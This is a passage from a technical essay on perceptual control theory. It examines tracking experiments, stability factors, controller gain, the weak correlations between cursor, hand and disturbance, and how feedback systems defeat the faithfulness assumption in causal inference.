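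Bourbon and Powers' model has no delay. With a rate of 8.64, a delay of 0.18 seconds would make it unstable, and people generally need at least about that long to respond to something they see. So either the rate is too high or the participant was partly anticipating the target. Anticipation is quite possible because the target in the first phase moved in a perfectly regular pattern. Parker and colleagues included a delay in their model, and they note that it oscillates when high gains are combined with long delays.

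*cpCST* (MacKay-Brandt, Garcia-Barnett and colleagues, 2025) uses the limit itself as a measure, in a task adapted from one developed for NASA to evaluate pilots. A disk's distance from the centre of a screen grows unless the participant tilts a controller to counter it, and the rate of growth rises during the test. In the simplest model, a person with a delay of 0.2 seconds loses control when that rate passes 5 per second. The researchers had each of 166 adults lose control ten times and averaged each person's last three limits. This average doesn't give the person's loop gain, and it can't be used to calculate a stability factor because the task has no external disturbance.

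### One controller, many stability factors

With these pieces in place, it is possible to work out what *S* a given gain should produce. For the simple controller at the start of this section, with no lag and no noise, the variance of the output effect is *G*² / (1 + *G*)² times the variance of the disturbance, and the observed variance is 1 / (1 + *G*)² times it. Dividing their expected sum by the observed variance gives

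*Vexp* / *Vobs* = (1 + *G*)² + *G*²

A gain of 3 gives a ratio of 25 and an *S* of −4. A gain of 6.6 gives about −9, and a gain of 30 gives about −42. For the blood-pressure reflex, with its gain of 2, *S* would be −2.6. To go the other way, a good approximation is

*G* ≈ (1 − *S*) / √2 − ½

By this formula, Powers' subjects had gains between about 3 and 6.6, not 30 or more.

Both sets of numbers can be right because they refer to different disturbances. The fitted gain of at least 30 is the steady gain, which applies when disturbances are slow enough for the hand to catch up completely. The stability factor reflects all of the cursor's movement, including its response to the fastest disturbances present. Powers' disturbance had a bandwidth of 0.2 Hz. If his subjects had the same rate as Bourbon and Powers' participant, a steady gain of 30 would have fallen to 6.7 at that frequency, and a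 steady gain of 1,000 to 6.9.

The table gives *S* for one controller under five disturbances. The controller is an integrator with a rate of 8.64 per second and no delay or noise. An integrator's correction lags its error by a quarter of a cycle, so the ratio of expected to observed variance for a single sine wave is 1 + 2*G*².

| Disturbance | Gain | *S* |
|---|---|---|
| Sine wave, 0.02 Hz | 69 | −96 |
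| Sine wave, 0.2 Hz | 6.9 | −8.8 |
| Sine wave, 0.5 Hz | 2.8 | −3.0 |
| Random, equally strong at all frequencies up to 0.2 Hz and absent above | 6.9 and over | −16 |
| Random, fading gradually above 0.2 Hz | varies | −2.8 |

In ordinary usage, both random disturbances have a bandwidth of 0.2 Hz. The second comes from the simplest kind of smoothing filter, and half of its variance lies above 0.2 Hz, where the controller is weak. Powers gave the bandwidth but not the shape of his filter. His range of −4 to −9 falls between the two results, so the lag of an ordinary controller could account for it without any noise. Because the stability factor depends on the filter's shape, one can't compare values from two laboratories without knowing how each smoothed its disturbance.

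People do add noise, and the first run in Bourbon and Powers' experiment gives an idea of how much. The correlation between cursor and target was .977, and the cursor moved an average of 0.89 units for each unit the target moved. If the target's movement is treated as the disturbance, *S* was about −5. Their fitted controller, tracking the same target without noise, would have an *S* of about −9. Its error variance is 1.9% of the target's variance, compared with 5.0% for the person. Lag therefore accounts for somewhat less than half of the person's error variance, and the rest comes from whatever the model leaves out, such as unsteadiness, delay or a habit of turning back too early.

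The effect of noise depends on where it enters the loop. If a hand tremor moves the cursor, the person sees the movement and corrects it like any other disturbance, if it is slow enough. But a mistake in what the person sees makes them correct an error that isn't there, and a higher gain only makes the cursor follow the mistake more closely. For the simple controller with a gain of 30, sensing errors with a standard deviation 15% as large as the disturbance's shrink *S* in magnitude from −42 to −8.4, and at 30% *S* is −3.9. The same amount of noise added to the output would hardly change *S*.

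Either noise or lag could therefore account for the whole gap, and we can't tell from the two kinds of number Powers published how much each contributed. When he gave a real subject and a simulated controller with about 2% random noise a stick whose effect reversed near the centre, the two behaved almost identically, except in the simulation's first move. But people can see the position of a bar next to a row of dots much more accurately than to 2% of the screen. In slow, smooth tracking, the gap probably comes mostly from lag, and partly from unsteady movement.

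### What a single gain combines

Powers interpreted a controller's gain as a sign of how much an error matters to the person. In *DEMO2* he associates a large output constant with fussiness and a small one with "who cares?" A person might also correct slowly for other reasons. Someone with poor eyesight should not chase every apparent movement of a target, and someone with a stiff wrist may prefer a small error to a large effort.

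Straub, Rothkopf and Diedrichsen (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, separated these reasons using optimal control theory, which works out the best actions for a given goal, set of costs and amount of uncertainty. In their model, the person estimates the target's position with a Kalman filter, which at each moment shifts the estimate part of the way towards what the person currently sees. The shift is smaller when the person's vision is noisier. The person then moves the cursor part of the way towards the estimate, and moves it less when movement is more costly. Motor noise adds a random error to each movement. In the fullest version of the model, the person may also have mistaken beliefs about how the target moves.

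A simplified version of the model, with a target that takes a random step at each moment, shows how a single gain merges the first two causes. Suppose that one person sees perfectly but finds movement effortful, and gives a movement twice the weight of a tracking error of the same size. The best policy is to close half of the gap at each step. Another person moves without effort but sees poorly, with visual errors whose variance is twice that of the target's steps. The best policy is to move the estimate of the target's position halfway towards each new sighting and put the cursor on the estimate, which also closes half of the gap that the person sees at each step. Fitting a single gain to each person's records would give the same number for both.

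The records would differ only in that the cursor of the person with poor eyesight also follows that person's visual errors. If the other person had a shaky hand with the right amount of motor noise, even that difference would disappear. When both kinds of noise are present, they affect the cursor differently over time, because motor noise reaches it directly, whereas visual errors pass through the estimate first.

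Straub and colleagues first tested whether their method could recover known values from simulated data. With two minutes of tracking, the 95% range for perceptual noise ran on average from 0.8 to 1.3 times the true value. They then reanalysed an earlier experiment in which three people used a mouse to follow a blurred spot on a noisy background. The spot came in six widths, some harder to see than others. They let perceptual noise differ between widths but assumed that the cost of movement and motor noise stayed the same, which helps to separate the three quantities.

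The same three people had also judged the spot's position in a conventional test of vision, which gave an independent measure of perceptual noise. A model containing only the Kalman filter, which attributes all errors to vision, overestimated this noise by an average factor of 3.46 for the five easier widths, and the full model reduced the factor to 2.39. For the hardest width, the factors were 5.87 and 4.40. The full model comes closer, but a factor of more than two is still a large disagreement. Straub and colleagues point out that conventional tests of vision also disagree with one another, and that people might give up following a target they can barely see.

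The full model also explained the tracking better than the versions without costs, even after accounting for its extra parameters. It did best for all three people in this experiment and for two of three in another, where participants followed a target with a finger. Two of the three people in the mouse experiment behaved as if the target tended to keep moving in the same direction, although its steps were random.

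Straub and colleagues compared only versions of the optimal-control model, so their results don't show how much better the full model would predict a person's movements than an integrating controller with a single rate, like Bourbon and Powers'. The difference might be small, given that in Parker and colleagues' experiment even other people's parameters predicted a person's movements nearly as well as their own. The choice of model matters more for interpreting the parameters. Parker and colleagues suggest that therapists could use individual models to assess people with movement problems after neurological injury. A low fitted gain would show that the person corrects errors slowly, but not whether the cause is poor vision or the effort of moving, and a therapist would treat the two differently.

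## What do the correlations between disturbance, action and variable show?

Correlations can be calculated from records of the disturbance, the output effect and the variable, whereas estimating a gain also requires a model of the controller. In Powers' tracking experiments, the disturbance's correlation, in absolute value, was above .99 with the handle but below .1 with the cursor. The correlation between cursor and handle was usually as low, and for well-practised subjects it was often .00. People who do well at the tracking task in *Nature of Control* get similar correlations, usually between −.2 and .2 for cursor and mouse, and between −.99 and −1 for mouse and disturbance.

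The disturbance can affect the hand only through the cursor, yet the disturbance and the hand correlate almost perfectly, while the cursor correlates with neither. Powers pointed out that anyone using a standard experimental design would conclude that the cursor contributes nothing to the behaviour.

### Why the cursor correlates with neither

A proportional controller doesn't produce this pattern. If *o* = −*Gv*, the cursor is a scaled-down copy of the disturbance, *d* / (1 + *G*). Without noise, it therefore has a correlation of exactly 1 with the disturbance and −1 with the output, whatever the gain.

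Noise could hide these correlations, but it would also weaken the one between hand and disturbance. With a gain of 30, enough noise to reduce the cursor–disturbance correlation to .1 would leave the hand–disturbance correlation at about −.95, whereas Powers found one stronger than −.99. With a larger gain, noise could hide the cursor–disturbance correlation while weakening the hand–disturbance correlation less, but a person's delay would make control unstable at a much larger gain if the gain took full effect immediately.

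An integrating controller does produce the pattern. If the reference value is zero, the hand moves at a speed of −*k* times the cursor's position, so

*v* = −(1/*k*) × (rate of change of *o*)

The cursor's position therefore depends on the hand's velocity, not its position. A hand that rises through some height must come down through it again, or it would leave the screen. At every height, upward and downward movements balance over time, so the hand's position doesn't correlate with its velocity.

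*When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) proves, under two sets of conditions, that a smoothly changing quantity *x* has zero correlation with its own rate of change. The first covers a period in which *x* starts and ends at the same value without being constant throughout. The average of *x* times its rate of change is half the change in *x*² divided by the length of the period, so the correlation is exactly zero. The second covers unlimited time and requires only that the averages and the correlation exist. Some such condition is necessary, because an exponentially growing quantity is proportional to its rate of change, and the two correlate perfectly.

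Kennaway then simulated an integrating controller with a rate of 100 per second. The reference value was fixed, and a smooth random disturbance changed over about one second, a hundred times as long as the controller took to settle. Over 1,000 seconds, the standard deviation of the disturbance was 23.2 times that of the error. Output and disturbance correlated at −0.999, output and variable at 0.002, and variable and disturbance at 0.043.

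Kennaway treats both small correlations as indistinguishable from zero. Two unrelated waveforms of this kind, in runs of the same length, correlate by chance with a standard deviation of 0.023, so he disregards anything below about 0.05. But the 0.043 is real. Because *v* = *o* + *d*, the variance of *v* is the sum of its covariances with *o* and *d*. If *o* and *d* vary equally, then

corr(*v*, *o*) + corr(*v*, *d*) = SD(*v*) / SD(*d*)

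where SD is the standard deviation. The right-hand side is 1/23.2, or 0.043. Since the correlation with the output is almost zero, nearly all of this has to appear in the correlation with the disturbance. Kennaway also reports that his numbers changed between runs only in the third decimal place, which chance correlations would not do.

The same sum constrains Powers' results. At an *S* of −4, the two small correlations must add up to about .28, so they cannot both be below .1. Both can be below .1 only if *S* is more negative than about −6, which is true for only part of the range he gave.

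When people track, much of the cursor's remaining movement is noise. In Marken's online demonstration *Stimulus-Response vs. Control*, the disturbance repeats itself halfway through a one-minute run. The mouse movements in the two halves typically correlate at about .99, but the cursor movements correlate at close to 0 and rarely above .3. Without noise, the cursor movements would repeat too. If the noise in the two halves is independent, a correlation below .3 means that less than a third of the cursor's variance comes from a consistent response to the disturbance. That is less than the share due to lag in Bourbon and Powers' participant, which suggests that unsteadiness matters more in slow tracking than their data alone indicate.

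Marken concludes that no aspect of the cursor's movement seems to serve as the cause of the mouse movements. That goes too far, and he adds himself that the cursor does cause them, with the effect of the mouse on the cursor masking the connection. Integration explains how two cursor records that hardly resemble each other can lead to nearly identical mouse records. Each contains the same small, slow errors among larger, quicker jitters. The jitters mostly cancel as the hand accumulates the error, while the slow errors add up to a large movement. (Visitors who suspect that they are repeating the first half from memory can try it with their eyes closed. The cursor then wanders far from the target.)

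### What the correlations miss

The table compares five simple cases. In the last two, the unrelated hand movement varies as much as the disturbance.

| System | *d* and *o* | *v* and *d* | *v* and *o* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, gain 0.5 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.58 |
| Proportional, gain 30 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −42 |
| Integrating, 8.64 per second, 0.2 Hz sine wave | −0.99 | 0.14 | 0 | −8.8 |
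| Exact cancellation plus unrelated hand movement | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.73 |
| Unrelated hand movement only | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |

With a gain of 0.5, the cursor moves two thirds as far as it would with no control, but the disturbance–output correlation is −1. *S* reflects the weak control because, unlike a correlation, it depends on the size of the output.

A correlation of −1 doesn't require a controller. Kennaway gives the example of a ball in a bowl. If someone pushes the ball slowly to one side, gravity pushes it back with a force that grows with its displacement, so the displacement and the restoring force are both proportional to the push. All three correlations are the same as for a proportional controller. The ball stays displaced for as long as the push lasts, whereas an integrating controller brings the variable back to its reference value. A variable that resists a disturbance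 but still correlates strongly with it may therefore be weakly controlled, or it may only be pushed back by a passive force such as gravity or a spring.

The fourth row of the table could describe either of two people. One has a severe tremor that moves the cursor as much as the disturbance would have. The other controls the cursor almost perfectly but is deliberately moving it along a chosen path. Kennaway simulated the second case by letting the reference value vary as much as the disturbance. The variable followed its reference at a correlation of 0.998, and the disturbance–output correlation dropped from −0.999 to −0.718. Control was as good as before, but the output now depended on the changing reference as well as the disturbance. Without knowing the reference value, one can't tell from the correlations whether movement unrelated to the disturbance is intended or a failure of control.

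Outside the laboratory, the observer rarely knows the whole disturbance. In another simulation, Kennaway split it into two parts and treated the one with a tenth of the variance as unmeasured. The measured part correlated with the output at −0.947. If an observer took this part for the whole disturbance and calculated *S* from the correlation, assuming that disturbance and output had equal variances, the result would be about −3.3. The true value was about −30. Adding the output to the measured disturbance doesn't recover the variable. The sum correlated with the variable at only 0.132, because the standard deviation of the unmeasured part was about seven times that of the variable. It is therefore better to measure the variable directly, if possible, than to reconstruct it.

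One also has to correlate the disturbance with the output's *effect* on the variable, rather than with the output itself. Suppose that a stick sets a cursor's speed. To cancel a slow push on the cursor's position, the hand has to match how fast the push is changing, so the stick's angle hardly correlates with the push. In Kennaway's simulation of such a system, the output correlated at −0.031 with a disturbance that acted directly on the variable, although the variable correlated with its reference at 0.997. If the disturbance acts on the speed too, the stick mirrors it again. *Slower Visuomotor Corrections with Unchanged Latency are Consistent with Optimal Adaptation* uses a task of this kind and compares it to steering a car on a windy day. For an agent whose actions each move a cursor by one step, the output effect is the running total of the steps, and correlating single actions with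 the disturbance would make good control look like no control.

A near-zero correlation between variable and output is not evidence of control either. Kennaway slowed his integrating controller until it took about one second to settle, and sped up the disturbance until it changed about every tenth of a second. The controller could no longer keep up, and its output correlated with neither the disturbance nor the variable. The correlation between output and variable had also been near zero when control was good, because in both cases the output was the accumulated error.

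### Delays and lagged correlations

The unshifted correlation between disturbance and output, which compares the two records at the same moment, is the right one for measuring the strength of control. The output always trails the disturbance a little, and this delay causes error. Shifting one record in time until the correlation is strongest gives an estimate of the delay but hides the error. With a rate of 8.64 per second and a disturbance at 0.5 Hz, the correlation is −0.94 and *S* is −3.0. Shifting the output by 0.11 seconds brings the correlation to −1, although control is no better.

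The best shift also does not measure the person's reaction time. The controller in this example has no delay, and its output trails because it takes time to accumulate. If a disturbance rises steadily, the output must rise equally fast, which requires a constant error. Delaying a constant error does not change it, so the output trails by 1/*k* seconds whatever the delay. But a delay limits how large *k* can be. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and a crossover frequency of 0.8 Hz, *k* is about 5 per second, so the output trails a slow disturbance by about 0.2 seconds, which happens to equal the delay. The model that Parker and colleagues fitted estimates delay and output gain separately, which a single best shift cannot do.

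Kennaway also simulated a delay between the output and its effect on the variable. The correlations hardly changed as long as the gain was low enough for the loop to be stable, and shifting the records to allow for the delay made no difference. His delays had to be short, though, at most about a hundredth of the time the disturbance took to change.

Longer time shifts do reveal a correlation between cursor and hand. If the disturbance's autocorrelation follows a bell curve, the best shift raises the cursor–hand correlation of a noise-free integrating controller from 0 to about 0.6 in size. The correlation is weaker in human data, where Marken's stimulus–response model explained 12% of the variance, equivalent to a correlation of about .35. Shifting the noise-free records the other way gives an equally strong correlation of the opposite sign, so it doesn't show which variable is driving the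 other.

Readers raised the same objection to an earlier online post by Kennaway, *Causality does not imply correlation*. His example was a capacitor, which passes a current proportional to the rate of change of the voltage across it. The voltage completely determines the current, but if the voltage wanders at random, the two have zero correlation. A commenter replied that the whole history of the voltage causes the current, so the voltage at one instant shouldn't be expected to correlate with it. The commenter suggested comparing the current with the voltage just before and just after, which reveals the relationship. Kennaway answered that people would make this comparison only if they already suspected the relationship. He also showed that the relationship disappears from the data if the readings are too far apart. If the voltage takes one second to become unrelated to its earlier value,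 readings more than a second apart form a structureless cloud. Tracking programs take dozens of readings a second, so the commenter's remedy works in tracking experiments, but Kennaway's warning applies to slower records, such as an annual survey.

### Finding the controlled character

Marken based a game on the small correlation between a controlled variable and its disturbance. In *The Test for the Controlled Variable*, three characters move around a screen among oncoming doughnuts. The mouse moves all three at once, and each has its own disturbance. The player picks one character and makes it dodge the doughnuts or eat them. To identify that character, the program continuously correlates each character's movements with its disturbance and picks the one with the lowest correlation. The chosen character then turns into someone else, and the player can switch to another.

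The rule works because the player cancels only one of the disturbances. Each of the other two characters is moved by its own disturbance plus the mouse movement that cancels the chosen character's disturbance. If all three disturbances vary equally and are unrelated, and the player holds the chosen character still, each of the other two correlates with its own disturbance at about .71, while the chosen character's correlation is close to 0.

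The stability factor *S* would wrongly suggest poor control here, because the player is steering the character from place to place and its position varies a lot. The position's correlation with the disturbance stays low because the player's choice of path is unrelated to the disturbance. But deliberate movement narrows the gap between this correlation and those for the other two characters. Their positions correlate with their disturbances at about .58 if the chosen path varies as much as a disturbance, and at about .29 if it has ten times the variance.

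Short records reduce the margin further. Scaled from Kennaway's figure, the standard deviation of chance correlations over ten seconds would be about .23 for disturbances that vary as quickly as his, and larger for slower ones. Two disturbances that happen to move alike are also hard to tell apart. If they correlate at .8 for a while, an action that cancels one also cancels most of the other, and the correlation between the second character and its disturbance drops to about .32.

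The rule can also pick a variable that the player cannot affect. Suppose the program had a fourth character that the mouse did not move. If only its disturbance moved it, the correlation would be 1 and the program would never choose it. But if some other animation moved it ten times as far as the disturbance did, the correlation would be about .1, as low as for a well-controlled character. If a fault kept the disturbance from reaching it, the correlation would be about zero. The page doesn't discuss such cases, and they can't arise in the game as Marken describes it, because both the mouse and a disturbance move every character.

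In other settings, the tester must also check that the disturbance is large enough to move the variable noticeably if nobody opposes it, and that the output mirrors the disturbance. In the game, the correlation between the mouse and a character's disturbance is about −.99 if the player is holding the character still, about −.71 if the player's path varies as much as the disturbance, and about 0 if the mouse doesn't affect the character. The rule also needs a cut-off, because one of the correlations will be the lowest even if the player has let go of the mouse.

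### Does causation require correlation?

Many methods try to infer causes from observations alone. They represent causes as arrows in a diagram, and most assume that causally connected variables are correlated unless the diagram itself implies otherwise, an assumption called faithfulness. *One Thing Leads to Another* (2026), an introduction to methods for data recorded over time, still lists faithfulness among the typical assumptions, though it notes that some methods handle violations. Two causal paths could violate it by cancelling exactly and leaving no correlation, but the usual defence is that this would take an unlikely coincidence. *Causal Discovery for Irregularly Time Series with Consistency Guarantees* (2025) states that violations typically occur only under "specific and rare parameterizations".

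Kennaway argues that control systems routinely break the assumption. The correlation between cursor and hand is low because the controller removes the effect of the disturbance from the variable, not because *k* happens to have a particular value. He surveys several methods that extend causal inference to feedback and finds that each one either excludes control systems through its assumptions or gives wrong results for them. With some, the advice is to take readings far enough apart to ignore short-lived effects, which removes the only evidence of the loop.

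In Kennaway's tracking-like simulation, treating both small correlations as zero gives a causal graph in which an arrow joins the disturbance to the hand and the cursor is unconnected. Kennaway says that collecting more data wouldn't help. He is right about cursor and hand, but a longer record would establish that the 0.043 correlation between cursor and disturbance is real, and the result would then be worse. A standard method of causal inference would find that cursor and hand don't correlate with each other, that both correlate with the disturbance, and that cursor and hand do correlate once the disturbance is held fixed. It would therefore give the cursor and the hand as joint causes of the disturbance. An experimenter whose computer generates the disturbance would notice the mistake, but somebody studying hormones might not.

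Blom and Mooij (2021), in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, found the same kind of error in a wider class of systems, in which a variable responds briefly to a lasting change and then returns to its old value, as it does under an integrating controller. They show that the diagram that correctly describes which variables in such a system are independent need not describe the effects of an intervention. They suggest that this may explain why algorithms applied to data on protein signalling in cells sometimes draw arrows that disagree with what biologists believe. They derive one diagram for independence and another for interventions from the system's equations, which requires a candidate set of equations.

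Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, accepts that self-regulating systems often violate faithfulness and that the argument from unlikely coincidences doesn't cover them, but he denies that this undermines causal inference. His example is the Watt governor, which steadies a steam engine. When the engine speeds up, spinning weights swing outwards and close a valve, which reduces the steam and slows the engine. A brief change in the load therefore affects the speed a moment later but not long afterwards. A diagram that connects the load now with the speed a hundred steps later, through every step in between, violates faithfulness. Separate diagrams of the short-term changes and of the settled engine are both correct when applied at the right time scale. He even suggests that causal inference is possible only because of such failures, since they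 keep short-lived influences from spreading into everything that happens later.

Timing can cause similar trouble without any feedback. *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* (2025) gives an example in which aspirin cures a headache at hour 2, and a headache at hour 8 keeps someone off work at hour 10. If a single variable stands for "headache" at both times, aspirin is related to headache and headache to absence, but aspirin is unrelated to absence. An algorithm then draws an arrow from absence to headache, which is backwards in time.

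Weinberger and Kennaway disagree less than they seem to, because Weinberger asks whether a correct causal model of a self-regulating system exists, while Kennaway asks whether one could discover it from correlations. Weinberger's solution requires knowing how quickly the system settles, which is part of what one is trying to find out about an unfamiliar system. He also says that nobody has yet worked out systematically what correlations his dynamic models imply.

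In the settled model of the tracking task, the disturbance causes the hand's position, and the cursor stays at its reference value regardless of either. This is correct for lasting changes. If the computer holds the disturbance at 10 units, the hand moves to −10 and the cursor returns to its reference value. But the model leaves out the path from cursor to hand, so it implies that the hand would keep mirroring the disturbance even if the person could not see the cursor. When Powers' strip of cardboard covered the cursor, the hand stopped mirroring the disturbance.

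## When does the stability factor mislead?

An experimenter calculates *S* for the variable they guess is controlled, and *S* can be negative even when the guess is wrong, as Powers's four-cursor display shows. In Experiment 5, subjects held one cursor still with a stick that moved cursors 1 and 3 one way and cursors 2 and 4 the other. In Experiment 6, Powers asked subjects to hold some other aspect of the display constant, without telling them which. Most were baffled, and some needed broad hints before they saw that they could, for example, keep cursor 1 level with cursor 4 while both moved up and down.

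### Candidates that overlap

Suppose the four disturbances are independent, each has a variance of 1, and someone holds cursor 1 perfectly still. The stick's effect on cursor 1 is then −*d*₁, the opposite of that cursor's disturbance. The stick pushes cursor 2 the other way, so cursor 2 moves by *d*₂ + *d*₁, which has a variance of 2. The expected variance is also 2, so *S* is 0 for cursor 2, and the same holds for cursors 3 and 4.

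Now suppose the tester guesses that the person is controlling the difference in height between cursors 1 and 2. The stick moves this difference twice as far as it moves either cursor, so its effect has a variance of 4. The two disturbances add 2, which makes the expected variance 6. But cursor 1 isn't moving, so the difference has the same variance as cursor 2, which is 2. The ratio of expected to actual variance is 3, and *S* is 1 − √3, or −0.73. *S* is negative even though nobody is controlling the difference, because part of the disturbance acting on it is *d*₁, which the person is cancelling.

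The error also occurs in the other direction. If the person keeps cursor 1 level with cursor 4, the stick has to offset only half the difference between their disturbances, because it moves both cursors. Cursor 1 then moves by the average of *d*₁ and *d*₄, so its variance is 0.5, while its expected variance is 1.5. The ratio is again 3, and cursor 1 alone has an *S* of −0.73. The table gives *S* for several candidates, assuming perfect control and equally spaced cursors.

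| Candidate | Person holds cursor 1 still | Person keeps 1 level with 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor 1 | controlled | −0.73 |
| Cursor 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cursor 4 | 0 | −0.73 |
| Difference between 1 and 2 | −0.73 | −0.41 |
| Difference between 1 and 4 | −0.73 | controlled |
| Difference between 3 and 4 | 0 | −0.41 |
| Cursors 1, 2 and 4 in a straight line | −0.46 | −0.11 |
| Cursors 1, 3 and 4 in a straight line | +0.11 | −0.11 |

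Powers wrote that a positive *S* means that positive feedback exists. The last row has a positive *S* with no positive feedback anywhere, because the movement that steadies cursor 1 happens to disturb that line.

A nonzero *S* is therefore not enough to identify the controlled variable, and the tester has to calculate *S* for every candidate and rank them. In this display the ranking is easy because the controlled cursor typically scored −4 to −9. It would be harder if the disturbances were correlated, as they often are outside a laboratory. If the disturbances of cursors 1 and 3 correlated at .9, holding cursor 1 still would give cursor 3 an *S* of −2.2.

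Ranking also finds only the best candidate on the list. If the person kept cursor 1 level with cursor 4, a tester who considered only single cursors would find those two tied at −0.73. One stick can't control two independently disturbed cursors, so the tie probably means that the person is controlling some combination of them.

### Comparing models of rival candidates

Some candidate variables are so alike that they all score well. In the rectangle task described earlier, someone who controls the area of a 10 by 10 rectangle makes almost the same adjustments as someone who controls its perimeter. One remedy is to choose disturbances that affect the candidates differently. If the rectangle starts 5 wide and 20 high and the disturbance raises its height to 22, a person controlling area narrows it to about 4.5, and a person controlling perimeter narrows it to 3.

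Another remedy is to simulate a controller for each candidate variable and see which behaves more like the person. *More Mind Readings* (Marken, 2001) describes an early example from 1971, when Powers modelled rats that pressed a lever to avoid shocks. One model controlled the average rate of shocks and the other the probability of a shock in a fixed interval. Both came within one press per minute of the rats' behaviour, but the probability model fitted significantly better.

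Marken used the same approach in a 2014 experiment that varied the horizontal gap between cursor and target. Two participants each did ten one-minute trials, with an easy and a difficult target movement at each of five gaps. They could move the cursor only up and down, so they couldn't oppose the effect of a change in the gap on the angle, and the usual test wouldn't work. Marken therefore simulated a controller of angle and a controller of distance, and the angle controller scored much more like the participants.

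The angle controller got worse as the gap widened because, at wide gaps, doubling the gap halves the angle that a given miss produces, which halves the controller's response and so its loop gain. Because people may see vertical distances less well across a wide gap, Marken gave the distance controller a band around zero within which it detected no error, and widened the band with the gap. With these four extra parameters, it matched the participants' overall scores. The angle controller had tracked better than the participants at every gap. Adding slow random noise to its output, at 3% of the output range, brought its tracking close to theirs with one extra parameter.

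Once the scores were equal, Marken compared the cursor movements moment by moment. The angle controller's movements were closer to those of both participants, especially at wide gaps. The distance controller trailed the target at a roughly constant distance, whereas the participants' cursors wandered around it. Marken reports *p* < .011 for one participant and *p* < .025 for the other, but the printed *t* values and degrees of freedom give about .03 and .05 in a two-sided test.

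He concludes that distance is not the controlled variable. The results count against a distance controller with a blind band, but people's sight could worsen with the gap in other ways. At wide gaps, controlling the angle with a constant gain is mathematically equivalent to controlling the distance with a gain inversely proportional to the gap. The angle explanation is simpler, but the cursor movements can't separate the two explanations.

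A different task could distinguish control of the angle from control of the distance. If participants had to keep the cursor some way above the target while the gap changed during the run, someone holding the angle constant would raise the cursor as the gap widened, while someone holding the distance constant would leave it where it was.

### A reference value that moves

In Experiment 3, Powers asked subjects to move the cursor in a slow rhythmic pattern and to tell him when they had reached the pattern they meant to keep. At first there was no disturbance, and the stick and cursor moved in the same regular way. When the disturbance began, the cursor kept its rhythm but the stick moved irregularly. Powers judged this by eye and admitted that serious work would need a better method.

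*S* isn't that method, because it treats the intended movement as a failure of control. Suppose control is perfect and the pattern has *P* times the variance of the disturbance. The stick has to produce the pattern and cancel the disturbance, so the ratio of expected to observed variance is

*Vexp* / *Vobs* = 1 + 2/*P*

If pattern and disturbance vary equally, *S* is −0.73. If the pattern has ten times the variance, *S* is only −0.1.

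Marken found such low values in a 1983 experiment. A joystick moved a square and a diamond together in the same direction, while a separate slow disturbance acted on each. The subject moved one symbol back and forth in any way they liked, and switched to the other whenever a tone sounded. Marken continuously calculated the ratio for the square. He called it the stability factor, but he left out the square root, so control gives values above 1. Just before each tone, the ratio was between 1.20 and 2.01 when the subject had been moving the square, and between 0.73 and 1.14 when they had been moving the diamond. By the formula above, a perfect controller would produce ratios of 1.20 to 2.01 if the deliberate movement had about two to ten times the variance of the disturbance.

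If the tester knows the intended pattern, subtracting it from the cursor's position leaves the deviation from the pattern, and *S* works again. But a subject may keep the rhythm's size and speed while slipping out of step with the original, and a timing error of a tenth of a cycle gives the deviation 38% of the pattern's variance. Powers suggested treating amplitude, frequency and phase as separate candidate controlled variables, since a subject might control some and not others.

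If the pattern is unknown, the tester can check whether the disturbance has any systematic effect on the variable. Marken did this with five objects, looking for the one whose position had the correlation closest to zero with its disturbance, as he did in his later game with three characters. Deliberate movement shrinks the correlation. The regression slope, meaning how far the variable moves on average for each unit of disturbance, avoids this problem. It is about 1 for an uncontrolled object and about 0 for a well-controlled one, however much the person moves it on purpose. The slope still takes time to measure. If the deliberate movement has ten times the variance of a 0.2 Hz disturbance, the slope's standard error is about 0.65 after a one-minute run, which is too large to be useful, and about 0.2 after a ten-minute run.

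### How much data a run contains

Some of Marken's ratios are so close to 1 that they might be due to chance. Powers got odds of thousands or billions to one against chance by treating *S* as a number of standard deviations, but the odds also depend on how many independent readings a run contains.

A 60-second run gave Powers 3,600 readings, but far fewer independent ones, because the disturbance was slow. A signal with no frequencies above *W* that lasts *T* seconds contains only about 2*WT* independent values. Slepian's *On Bandwidth* states and proves a version of this rule, and TU Berlin's *Bandlimited Processes and Sampling* applies it to random signals, apart from small effects at the ends of the record. With *W* = 0.2 Hz, the rule gives 2 × 0.2 × 60 = 24 independent values for each of Powers' runs. The figure depends on the smoothing filter. With the simplest filter, the disturbance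 fades gradually above 0.2 Hz, and the equivalent number is about 75.

Marken treated his ratio as an *F* statistic based on 240 samples and calculated that it would exceed 1.2 by chance 5% of the time. In a control run, the subject moved the joystick without looking at the screen, and the ratio reached 1.26 at one of seven checks. That alone isn't surprising, since seven checks at 5% each would produce at least one false alarm about 30% of the time. But the *F* test assumes independent samples, and closely spaced readings of a slow disturbance aren't independent. It also assumes that the two variances come from separate data. Here they come from the same records and differ only through the covariance between action and disturbance, so it makes more sense to test the correlation between action and disturbance.

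With 24 independent readings and equal variances, a correlation of −0.34 or stronger, corresponding to an *S* of −0.23 or lower, arises by chance in 5% of runs. One run in a thousand reaches an *S* of −0.58. An *S* of −4 requires a correlation of −0.96, and the odds against this happening by chance are more than a trillion to one. Even with only six independent readings, they would be about 800 to one. Powers' main conclusion still holds, and he understated the odds for the controlled cursor.

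His values for uncontrolled cursors are more puzzling. On short runs they went as low as −1, which should happen about once in 80,000 cursors if each run has 24 independent readings, or about once in 400 if it has 12. Some runs were probably shorter than a minute, or some disturbances slower than the stated bandwidth suggests. It is therefore safer to measure the range of chance values, using runs like Marken's in which the subject can't see the variable, than to calculate it from a formula.

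Marken's main result also holds, by a simpler argument. For each subject, every ratio from a period spent moving the square was higher than every ratio from a period spent moving the diamond. With four periods of one kind and three of the other, this would happen by chance 1 time in 35 for one subject and about 1 time in 1,200 for both, however few independent readings each ratio is based on.

Statistical tests can't solve the problem of overlap, because they detect only that the stick's movements are related to a disturbance, and that relation can be real even when nobody controls the variable. The −0.73 for a difference that nobody controls has odds of about 18,000 to one against chance in a one-minute run, and a longer run would make the odds even more extreme.

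### Steady for some other reason

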